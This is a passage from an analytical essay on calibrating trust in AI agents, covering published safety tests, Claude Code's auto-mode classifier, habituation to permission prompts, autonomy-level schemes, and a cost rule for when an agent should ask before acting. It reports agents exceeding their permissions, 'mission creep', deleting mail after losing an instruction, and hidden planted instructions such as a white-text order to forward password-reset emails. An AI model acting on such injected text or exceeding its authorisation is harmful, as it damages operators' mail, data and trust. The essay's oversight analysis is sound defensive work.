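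*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what developers had made public by the end of 2025 and found nothing for 135 of 240 safety entries. According to its *Further Details* page, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. The developers may have run tests that they did not publish, and some will have published more since, but a buyer cannot use unpublished results to calibrate trust.

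Safety tests can be informative when vendors publish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the product's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Unlike most benchmarks, this test measures conduct as well as success.

The rates still cover only one kind of situation, which the vendor modelled on a past incident and chose to report. They were also measured without the product's safeguards. In a separate comparison with rival models, OpenAI likewise used a generic set-up without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its customers normally get. That is a fair way to compare models. The product is presumably safer than the figures suggest, but a buyer cannot tell by how much.

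Outside assessments of a model's conduct can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, as scoring GPT-6.2 Astra at 37.6% on alignment tasks, against 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, with much of the gain coming from health and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting. Yet Mowshowitz thinks that the same model often misjudges what its user wants and that "mission creep" is common. Both assessments could be right if the model is careful with patient records and overeager elsewhere. An operator who wants an agent to manage a mailbox would have to find out whether it is careful or overeager there.

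### What counts as a mistake

The second premise concerns authority and cost. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, spoke to three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful. The engineers liked it, and Anthropic says it caught more dangerous actions in internal tests than developers did by hand. They had nevertheless added limits of their own:

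- Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, goes back to approving each step when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous delete commands outright.
- Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people.
- Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens," Kunsman said.

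Anthropic published these stories to promote auto mode, so the customers are not a random sample. That makes their exceptions more interesting, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate them when advertising hands-off work.

Zhou's and Magnussen's exceptions are nearly the same. Both want to see what the agent tells other people before it goes out, as did all 20 students in the OpenClaw study. This also supports the other side of the argument, because a maker can often guess what an operator would allow, even though only the operator can grant permission. A maker could have every agent ask before it contacts anyone, which would satisfy most operators on the first day.

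A vendor's guesses work less well for details specific to one operator. No default could account for a client who must not hear the price before Thursday, or a supplier that sends its invoices in emails that look like newsletters. The harm from errors varies just as much between operators. A vendor could truthfully quote 99% accuracy for an agent that wrongly deletes one message in 100, but that agent may be excellent for someone whose mailbox is mostly advertising and unacceptable for a solicitor with court deadlines.

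### Evidence that goes out of date

AI agents' abilities change over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of that model. An operator who tried an agent on such work back then and gave up would now trust agents too little.

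A new version doesn't always bring an improvement, though. Between Epoch's two rounds, the score of Anthropic's leading Fable model rose from 65% to 82%, while the score of OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65% despite the move from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. The software around a model matters too. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that its newer results also used better scaffolding, the code that gives a model its tools and manages its work. An agent can therefore get better or worse at a job while the name of its model stays the same.

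However, people usually subscribe to an agent rather than buy it once. The maker could therefore retest every release and tell its customers what had changed, which would address much of the third premise. This retesting would not cover changes on the operator's side, such as a new job or a mailbox that has grown tenfold, unless the operator told the maker about them.

### What only the maker can do

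Someone could accept most of this and still object that it puts the burden on the wrong person. Operators do not control some of the most important protections. An agent that reads web pages and emails may encounter text that a stranger has planted to redirect it, such as an instruction in white letters on a white background to forward the user's password-reset messages. Operators cannot read every page before the agent does, and they cannot retrain the model to resist such text. A skilled operator can build a sandbox, which keeps the agent away from everything else on the computer, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, only the company can build one. Operators also cannot consult a log if the software does not keep one.

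Makers also see far more failures than operators do. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one session out of 10,000. An operator who runs 750 sessions has about a 7% chance of seeing it, whereas a company with a million sessions should expect about 100 cases. An operator whose 750 sessions all went well has therefore learned very little about rare disasters. For these, the first premise is backwards, because the maker has almost all the useful evidence.

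A product's default settings also affect how closely people supervise an agent. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, newer users kept that setting in most sessions. Now that auto mode is the default, Vorwerck reports, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before, across all use of the product. Few of those users can have deliberately decided to supervise it less. Anthropic's decision to change the default probably changed how far people rely on the agent more than any amount of advice to operators could have.

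Most people also lack the time or skill to design controls, and those who have both may be glad not to. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a similar system that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. Zhou shelved the project when Anthropic released auto mode. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, and Magnussen said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without monitoring. If a company with a platform team takes that view, it seems unreasonable to expect a private person to build their own safeguards. Some critics argue that makers already leave too much oversight to users.

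These objections change the conclusion. For rare and severe failures, an operator is better off choosing a well-protected product than trying to learn from experience. For common tasks, the maker or other users can supply a decent first estimate, and a cautious default can replace the judgement a new operator hasn't had time to form.

But most of these protections limit the harm from misplaced trust without correcting the trust itself. An undo button lets the operator reverse a wrong deletion, but only if they notice that the message has gone. Makers can miss mistakes too, because their records will probably show an unauthorised email as a completed task. Gusto found that auto mode's classifier had blocked something in roughly 10% of session transcripts, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions it let through.

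No purchase supplies knowledge of how the agent does on the operator's unusual tasks, or of what this operator permits and can tolerate losing. That is a narrower gap than the original claim suggests, and it could shrink further. An agent that did everything well and asked whenever its permission was unclear would deserve the same trust from everyone, as the brakes do. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because it tried the task on Claude Fable 5.1 and the model usually got it right the first time.

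### A checklist for choosing an agent

Operators have to learn some of what they need through use, so a product should let them do that safely. The table lists the features to look for and a quick way to test each one, preferably on a spare account. Given what happened to Yue, the spare account in a mailbox trial should hold about as many messages as the real one.

| Feature | How to test it | Why calibration needs it |
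|---|---|---|
| **Controls** | | |
| Separate permissions for reading, drafting, sending and deleting | Turn off deleting, then ask the agent to delete a message | The operator can rely on it for one task and not another |
| Limits that the software enforces | Check that the limit is a setting and not just a sentence in the instructions | An agent can lose or misread an instruction |
| A stop button within reach | Start a long job and stop it from a phone | Watching is no use to someone who can't intervene |
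| **Records** | | |
| A log of every action, with the full text of messages, that the software writes itself | Run a small job and compare the log with the mailbox | The agent's own summary may leave out its mistakes |
| Notice of changes to the model and default settings | Look for version numbers and dated release notes | The operator can tell when old evidence may not apply |
| **Reversal** | | |
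| Recovery of deleted and overwritten items | Delete a message and restore it a day later | Mistakes during the learning period stay affordable |
| A draft stage or delay before messages go out | Have the agent write to a second address, then cancel | Nobody can reliably recall a message after delivery |

Separate permissions and a complete log are the hardest features to do without. If an agent has neither, its operator can only trust it as a whole and cannot find out where that trust is misplaced. The agent may still be worth using to search messages through a read-only account. Having no way to undo the agent's actions is less serious if another service provides one, as many email providers do by keeping deleted messages for a few weeks.

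Buyers cannot easily test an agent's resistance to hidden instructions at home, so it makes sense to ask for published results that cover the whole agent, preferably from an outside tester. The AI Agent Index records the approval requirements, monitoring, emergency stops and sandboxing of 30 products as of the end of 2025. "None" in the index means the researchers confirmed that a feature was absent, while "None found" means they found no public information about it. Benchmark scores are most useful after these checks, for choosing which of the remaining agents to try first.

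## Deciding what the agent may do in each kind of task

Even when an agent has separate permissions for reading, drafting, sending and deleting, someone still has to set them. If the agent drafts well but deletes badly, any single setting loose enough for drafting is too loose for deleting. The operator can instead give the agent a role in each kind of task: advise, draft, act after approval, or act alone. An agent that advises on deletions marks the messages it would remove and leaves the operator to remove them. An agent that drafts a reply leaves it unsent. One that acts after approval shows the operator the reply and sends it once they agree, and one that acts alone sends it without asking.

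An agent that drafts replies can do its job without being able to send anything. An agent that acts after approval can send, and the operator relies on the agent or the software around it to ask first. The two can feel the same to an operator, who reads the reply and presses a button either way. Summer Yue's agent was able to delete mail and had been told to ask first, and it could still delete mail after it lost that instruction.

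### Levels of automation and of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation in this way since the 1970s. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The difference matters when the operator is away, because a level 6 system will act even if nobody responds.

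A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four types of automation, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The paper proposes choosing levels mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

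Clearing out old newsletters involves all four types. The agent has to find the newsletters, work out which ones the operator never opens, choose which to delete and then delete them. An operator could sensibly automate the finding and the analysis almost completely while still deleting the newsletters manually. But someone who types "tidy up my inbox" hands over all four steps at once, probably without noticing that they are separate.

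*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the user does | Example with a mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Writes the replies and asks the agent to shorten one |
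| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Splits the inbox with the agent and edits its drafts |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Tells the agent which clients come first |
| Approver | Deals with blockers and signs off consequential actions | Confirms messages to clients |
| Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | Reads the log |

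The labels can be confusing. Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the most hands-on of their five user roles, although the person who set up the agent and answers for its actions could take any of them. "Consultant" is worse because its meaning depends on the scheme. A user who is a "consultant" in Feng's scheme has an agent that takes the initiative. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, also describes one by Morris and colleagues that names levels after the AI's role, and there an AI "consultant" works only when a person calls on it. Anyone reading a product page that promises consultant-level autonomy should check whether the consultant is the user or the AI.

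To show that autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine giving the same research request to an agent at every level of autonomy, without changing its model or tools. A user in the consultant role might describe what the final report should contain, whereas an approver would only confirm the format that the agent had picked. By the same reasoning, a very capable agent may have to ask before every action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

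They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has plenty of autonomy and very little agency. An operator worried about deletions can reduce the agent's autonomy by making it ask first, or reduce its agency by removing the delete tool, which works even if the agent fails to ask.

The scheme is less helpful to someone setting up an agent for their own mailbox. Feng and colleagues wrote it for developers, and their proposed certificates would give each agent a single maximum level in a given environment, whereas a mailbox agent needs several levels at once. They also leave open how an agent could reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An operator can avoid some of that difficulty by listing in advance the kinds of action that need it.

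Some evidence suggests that tasks, and not just agents, differ in the way this approach assumes. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) sorted prompts into 30 types, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models. The models that tended to win differed substantially between types, and knowing a prompt's type helped to predict the winner. The study measured people's preferences between single chat answers, so it is weak evidence about agents that act. It does suggest that an operator should expect any one model to do better at some kinds of task than others.

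### What the OpenClaw students wanted

The 20 students who used OpenClaw in a study by Pochampally and colleagues made similar distinctions in their ratings. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent five tasks in the same order, on a computer with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how well it had succeeded, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

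| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

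The students trusted the agent least with the email, and their wish to approve its actions was by far the strongest there. Both ratings differed significantly from those for the submission check, even though a mistake in that check could have meant handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment. Supervision ratings were similar, at 2.60 for the email and 2.35 for the submission check, and did not differ significantly across the five tasks. The students seem to have wanted the agent to stop once, just before sending the email, which takes far less of a person's time than watching it throughout.

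High stakes alone don't produce this reaction, since people's wish for approval was weakest in the task with the highest stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it. But they classed the submission check as irreversible too, even though the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, and left any submitting to the student. With the email, the agent took the irreversible step itself. The comparison is therefore largely between an agent that advises and an agent that acts alone.

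The students also rated the email as the agent's least successful work, which may explain some of the distrust but probably not much of the wish for approval. The schedule scored half a point lower for success than the submission check, yet the wish for approval was only 0.15 higher for the schedule.

The study acknowledges that the email and the submission check differ in several ways at once and that its design can't separate them. Separating them would require an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as permanently deleting a private file, and a reversible one that other people do see, such as a calendar invitation. Another problem is that the email always came second, when the agent was still new to everyone. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without showing them to the user first, so some of the reaction was to one product's design.

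Twenty computer science students at one university are not typical users either. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious, but these users might be slower to imagine what could go wrong.

The study suggests that one person may reasonably want the same agent to have very different roles for different tasks. The ratings record what the students wanted, not how often the agent would have made a mistake, so they can't show which role it should have had in each task.

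### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" for the unease students felt when OpenClaw sent a decent email without their approval. They distinguish it from the disappointment of trusting a system that then makes an error. Delegation regret also differs from "automation surprise", which Sarter and Woods described in pilots who were confused when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. The students knew exactly what OpenClaw had done but wished it had asked first.

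A milder case came up in the scheduling task. Nobody had mentioned a file, and 8 of the 20 wrote that they were surprised to find the agent had saved one in their folder. The schedule was useful and the file did no damage.

A user can reasonably regret that an agent sent an email without a preview, even if the email turned out well. The student who had told the agent to send the email had a good reason for still wanting to review it, since they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. Nobody knows before an email goes out whether it will turn out well, so the user can be objecting to the general practice of sending without a preview, much as a passenger can object to a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing.

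The evidence that people feel this way is suggestive but not strong. The questionnaire asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, so the students were already looking for risks when all 20 named the missing confirmation. The researchers inferred regret by comparing the ratings with the comments, because none of the rating scales measured it. They also don't know whether the feeling would fade after a few months of good emails.

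If the complaint persists, a better model won't resolve it, because it isn't about quality. The students mostly asked for changes in procedure. When they chose from a list of safeguards, 15 wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

### When the agent should ask

An agent that asked before every action would cause no delegation regret, but it would save very little work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats whether to ask or act as a problem in decision theory. Horvitz's system, LookOut, read incoming email at Microsoft and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details, and it was meant to choose the option with the highest expected value.

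A simplified version works for any agent. Let *p* be the probability that the operator wants the action, *V* the value of a wanted action, *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of a question in time and distraction. If the agent asks, the operator approves the wanted actions and refuses the others, so they never suffer *L* but pay *c* every time. The expected values are:

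- Act without asking: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- Ask first: *pV* − *c*
- Do nothing: 0

The term *pV* appears in both of the first two lines, so it drops out of the comparison between them. The agent should ask rather than act when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

The agent should ask when the expected loss from acting without asking is greater than the loss from asking. Asking is also better than doing nothing only if *pV* is greater than *c*. These two conditions correspond to Horvitz's two threshold probabilities. The agent does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

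Suppose the agent has written an email to a client. The operator would want 98% of such emails to go out as they are, and sending a bad one costs $200 on average. Asking the operator first costs 50 cents, or about a minute of their time at $30 an hour. The expected loss from sending unasked is 0.02 × $200 = $4, eight times the cost of asking, so the agent should ask. Over 100 emails, the operator would spend $50 on questions to avoid two mistakes costing $400 in total. This assumes they catch every bad email, and asking is worth less if they miss some.

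If the agent is still right 98% of the time, asking stops being worthwhile once the average loss falls below $25. If the loss stays at $200, the agent would have to be wrong less than once in 400 emails. At ten client emails a week, that is one mistake every 40 weeks, so the operator would struggle to tell whether the agent had reached that standard. Reducing the loss, for example by using a mail service that keeps deleted messages for a month, is often easier than establishing that the agent is good enough.

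*p* has to be the probability that a draft is both good and authorised. If 98% of the drafts are good but the operator meant to hold back 3% of the good ones, *p* is about 95% and the expected loss rises to nearly $10.

Delegation regret adds one term to the rule. If the operator would pay *r* to avoid learning that an email, good or bad, was sent without their seeing it, the agent should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* + *r* > *c*. Even a perfect agent should then ask if *r* is more than 50 cents. The OpenClaw students' wish for confirmation could therefore have been rational even if they had no doubts about the agent's writing.

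How much a question disrupts the user depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz noted that an unwelcome action bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, and found that users reading longer messages wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help. Twenty questions in one batch at four o'clock are probably less disruptive than twenty spread over the day, although the emails then wait until four. LookOut also limited the damage from poor guesses by doing less. If it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. A mailbox agent can similarly leave a draft when it can't determine whether to send an email.

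The rule's inputs are guesses, and *L* is usually the worst of them. An average loss of $200 could mean that every bad email costs about $200, or that most cost nothing and one in a hundred loses a $20,000 client. The rule treats these cases alike. That makes sense for an operator who can absorb an occasional large loss, but if such a loss would ruin the operator, the agent should ask first even when the rule favours acting.

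### A role table for the mailbox

Several recent schemes list the features of a task that should determine how much to delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how easily someone can verify the work and how much private information it exposes. *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* (Eisele, 2026) adds who else relies on the system. For a mailbox, most of these features reduce to whether an action can be reversed, whether other people will see it, how much could be lost and how well the operator can judge the work.

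Reversibility and visibility mainly affect *L*, since a mistake does less harm if the operator can undo it before anyone notices. The operator's ability to judge the work affects whether asking for approval helps at all. An operator who speaks no Portuguese gains almost nothing from being asked to approve an email in Portuguese. People don't necessarily delegate less when they can't judge the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that among 20 professionals, those who delegated more of a data-science test completed more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

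In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) argues that "the autonomy level should follow the verification process, not the task name". On this view, you might give an agent more freedom to rewrite a payment system that has strong tests and an easy way to undo changes than to write documentation that nobody can check against anything. This usefully corrects the instinct that anything involving money needs the tightest control. But it depends on having good tests, and there are usually none for an agent's work in a mailbox.

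The table below is for an operator who runs a small business and whose mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days. The dollar amounts are examples.

| Task | Role | Can the operator undo it? | Who else sees it? | Loss from a mistake | Can the operator judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Act alone | There is nothing to undo | Nobody the operator deals with | Usually a wasted minute | Yes for what it finds, no for what it misses |
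| Draft a reply | Draft | Yes, by editing | Nobody until it goes out | Reading time | Yes, if they know the subject |
| Send to a colleague | Act alone, after a ten-minute delay | Only during the delay | One colleague | About $10, for a correction and some embarrassment | Yes |
| Send to a client | Act after approval | No | The client | About $200 | Yes, in about a minute |
| Delete | Advise | For 30 days, if they notice | Nobody | From nothing to a lost contract | Yes, but only message by message |
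| Pay | Draft | Rarely | The payee | The whole sum, say $2,000 | Partly, since a false invoice can look real |

Searching is the easiest case, but it has risks. An agent that searches the whole mailbox reads everything in it, including anything confidential, and some of the OpenClaw students were uneasy when the agent opened financial documents unrelated to their question. The operator also can't see what a search has missed, so if a lot depends on there being no earlier email from a client, it is worth searching again by hand.

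The different roles for colleagues and clients follow from the rule. With the same 98%, an email to a colleague has an expected loss of 0.02 × $10 = 20 cents, which is less than the 50 cents it costs to ask. The delay makes this level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, who doesn't let Claude Code's auto mode approve messages to other people, would presumably reject this entry. In a healthcare company, a message to the wrong colleague might contain a patient's details, in which case $10 is much too low an estimate of the loss.

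For deleting, the agent has the most restrictive role, advising, because in the running example it chooses correctly only 62% of the time. If checking a marked message costs the operator five cents and removing an unwanted one is worth ten cents, the expected value of a mark, *pV*, exceeds the cost of checking it, *c*, only when more than half of the marks are right. At 62%, the agent's suggestions are barely worth having. Because the agent only advises, the operator can also leave the delete permission off, so a forgotten instruction can't lead the agent to empty the mailbox.

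The agent gets the drafting role for payments for a similar reason. Even if only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, the expected loss per payment would be $2, four times the cost of asking. The agent could prepare the payment and ask for approval, but it is safer for the operator to pay through the bank's app, which the agent can't access. The operator should compare the account number with one already on file, because looking at an invoice is a poor way to tell whether it is genuine.

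These entries assume that the operator already has a rough idea of *p*. Someone who has just installed the agent doesn't, and should start with more cautious roles. Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by letting it work alone at first, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. That is reasonable in a sandbox test, but in a live mailbox it is better to start with the most human involvement and reduce it from there.

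It helps to write down each role and the reason for it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, calls for a registry of what the team delegates, at what level, why and with what results. It also tries to make taking work back from an agent routine, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more. One person with one mailbox doesn't need a framework but would still benefit from a note. An operator who has written "acts alone because I can cancel within ten minutes" will know which role to change if an update removes the delay.

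### Too many rules, and permissions that allow too much

Adding detail to a role table soon makes it useless. Six tasks, five groups of recipients, three levels of confidentiality and two time periods (working hours and evenings) would give 180 combinations. Pochampally and colleagues recommend letting users set autonomy for each type of action, but they warn that users may resort to settings that are far too loose or far too strict if the system is too complex. Those users would be no better off than with one setting for the whole agent.

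A new distinction is worth adding only if it changes the agent's role and can be applied without relying on the agent's judgement. The distinction between colleagues and clients meets both conditions, because they call for different roles and the software can tell them apart by their email addresses. A separate entry for "sensitive" messages fails the second condition, because the agent would have to decide which messages are sensitive, and a mistake would also remove the safeguard. Two general rules can replace many specific ones. If an action falls under two entries, such as an email to a colleague with a client copied in, the stricter role applies. If it falls under none, the agent only drafts or advises.

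Even a short table of permissions can fail if one of them allows more than its name suggests. An agent with permission to create mail filters can set one to delete every future message from a client or forward the entire mailbox to a stranger. An agent with permission to move messages between folders can move 3,000 of them to the trash, which the mail service empties after 30 days, so an operator could refuse it permission to delete and lose the messages anyway.

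Risks that come from combining permissions are harder to spot. The table above lets the agent search and write to colleagues on its own, and each entry looks reasonable. Together, they let it find the salary spreadsheet and send it to a colleague who asked for "the latest figures". The expected loss of 20 cents was for an ordinary reply and doesn't cover this risk.

Tired operators make the problem worse by granting broad permissions to stop the questions. Osmani calls this "permission laundering" and recommends tighter boundaries, such as lists of permitted commands and limits on where the agent can write. In the mailbox, the operator could let the agent write to colleagues without asking only when it is replying to people already in the conversation and attaching nothing. Any mail filter that deletes or forwards messages should meet the same conditions as deleting or sending them by hand,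 so in this table the agent may propose the filter and the operator creates it.

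## Approving plans and actions

When an agent needs approval to act, its safety depends on how well the operator reviews what it proposes. An operator who reads every client email before it goes out will stop most of the bad ones. If the operator approves emails without paying attention, the agent is in effect acting alone, and the operator is also wasting time.

An approval point is a moment when work stops until the operator agrees. It can come when the agent proposes a plan, just before a single action (as a permission prompt), partway through a long task, or before a result goes to anyone else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Monitoring fails if the operator looks away at the wrong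 moment, but an approval point only delays the work until they return.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company argues that the high approval rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex, and that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but these two percentages don't establish it.

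If 97% of the proposed actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. The same user will approve a smaller share of plans if each plan contains many decisions and one bad decision is enough to reject it. For example, if a plan contains 16 decisions, each with an independent 97% chance of being acceptable, the user would approve only 61% of plans, with the same attention and standards as for single actions.

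The approval rate depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the user notices. An operator needs to know the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops. Measuring it requires knowing which items are bad, usually because someone planted them.

People's settings are better evidence that they tire of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

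*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who agrees to a routine-looking request to run a setup script is approving whatever the script contains. People have little reason to read a prompt carefully if it won't help them decide.

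### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal that repeats and is nearly always harmless. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including charging purchases to their credit card and deleting their photos.

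At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings were for risky apps. An operator may see a hundred prompts a day, almost none of them dangerous, so their attention could well fade faster. In the brain-scanning study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that the response of visual areas dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to make up for the overall decline.

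Some warnings do work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) observed over 25 million browser warnings in real use. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Most people presumably see such warnings rarely, and usually when something is wrong. The study didn't isolate the effect of rarity, but its results fit the idea that people take a prompt more seriously when they see it less often.

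### People against an automatic check

To measure how often people catch dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

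People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

Having a person review the commands that auto mode let through would hardly have helped. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

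According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and the use of outside services. It decides whether an action could do serious harm, such as destroying data or sending private information elsewhere, and whether the user authorised it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because that job may belong to somebody else. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

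Anthropic was testing its own product in this experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator with a real mailbox. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The 89% also applies only to those commands. In a test, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who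 approve every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

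These sessions involved real work, but users had chosen how to run them. Engineers such as Chad Kunsman of Gusto, who checks every action by hand on live infrastructure, would have put some of the most dangerous work in the manual group. The comparison could also be distorted if the safety systems flagged the two groups at different rates. With invented rates of 1% for manual sessions and 3% for auto mode sessions, the serious harm found would amount to 6.3 cases per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. There could also be a bias against auto mode, because its sessions can run longer, leaving more time for something to go wrong.

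The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He was more worried about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Most of that resistance seems to come from the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

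People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

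Several differences could explain why that is so much higher than 13.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, made only 18 decisions, and met an unauthorised action more than a third of the time. There is probably no single human catch rate, so an operator shouldn't assume theirs is 13.6%. But Anthropic's experiment, with many technical prompts and hardly any dangerous ones, is closer to ordinary use of a coding agent.

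Yan also tested an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven unauthorised actions, and people then approved 46% of them. A check that only refers problems to a person stops only the problems that person catches. Auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks the action first.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

The basic rule for asking, (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, assumes that the operator catches every unwanted action. Let *d* be the share they actually catch. If the agent asks first, the operator still suffers the share of the expected loss that they fail to catch, (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*, and pays *c* for the question. Asking therefore pays when

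*d* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Take the email to a client again, where *p* is 98%, *L* is $200 and *c* is 50 cents.

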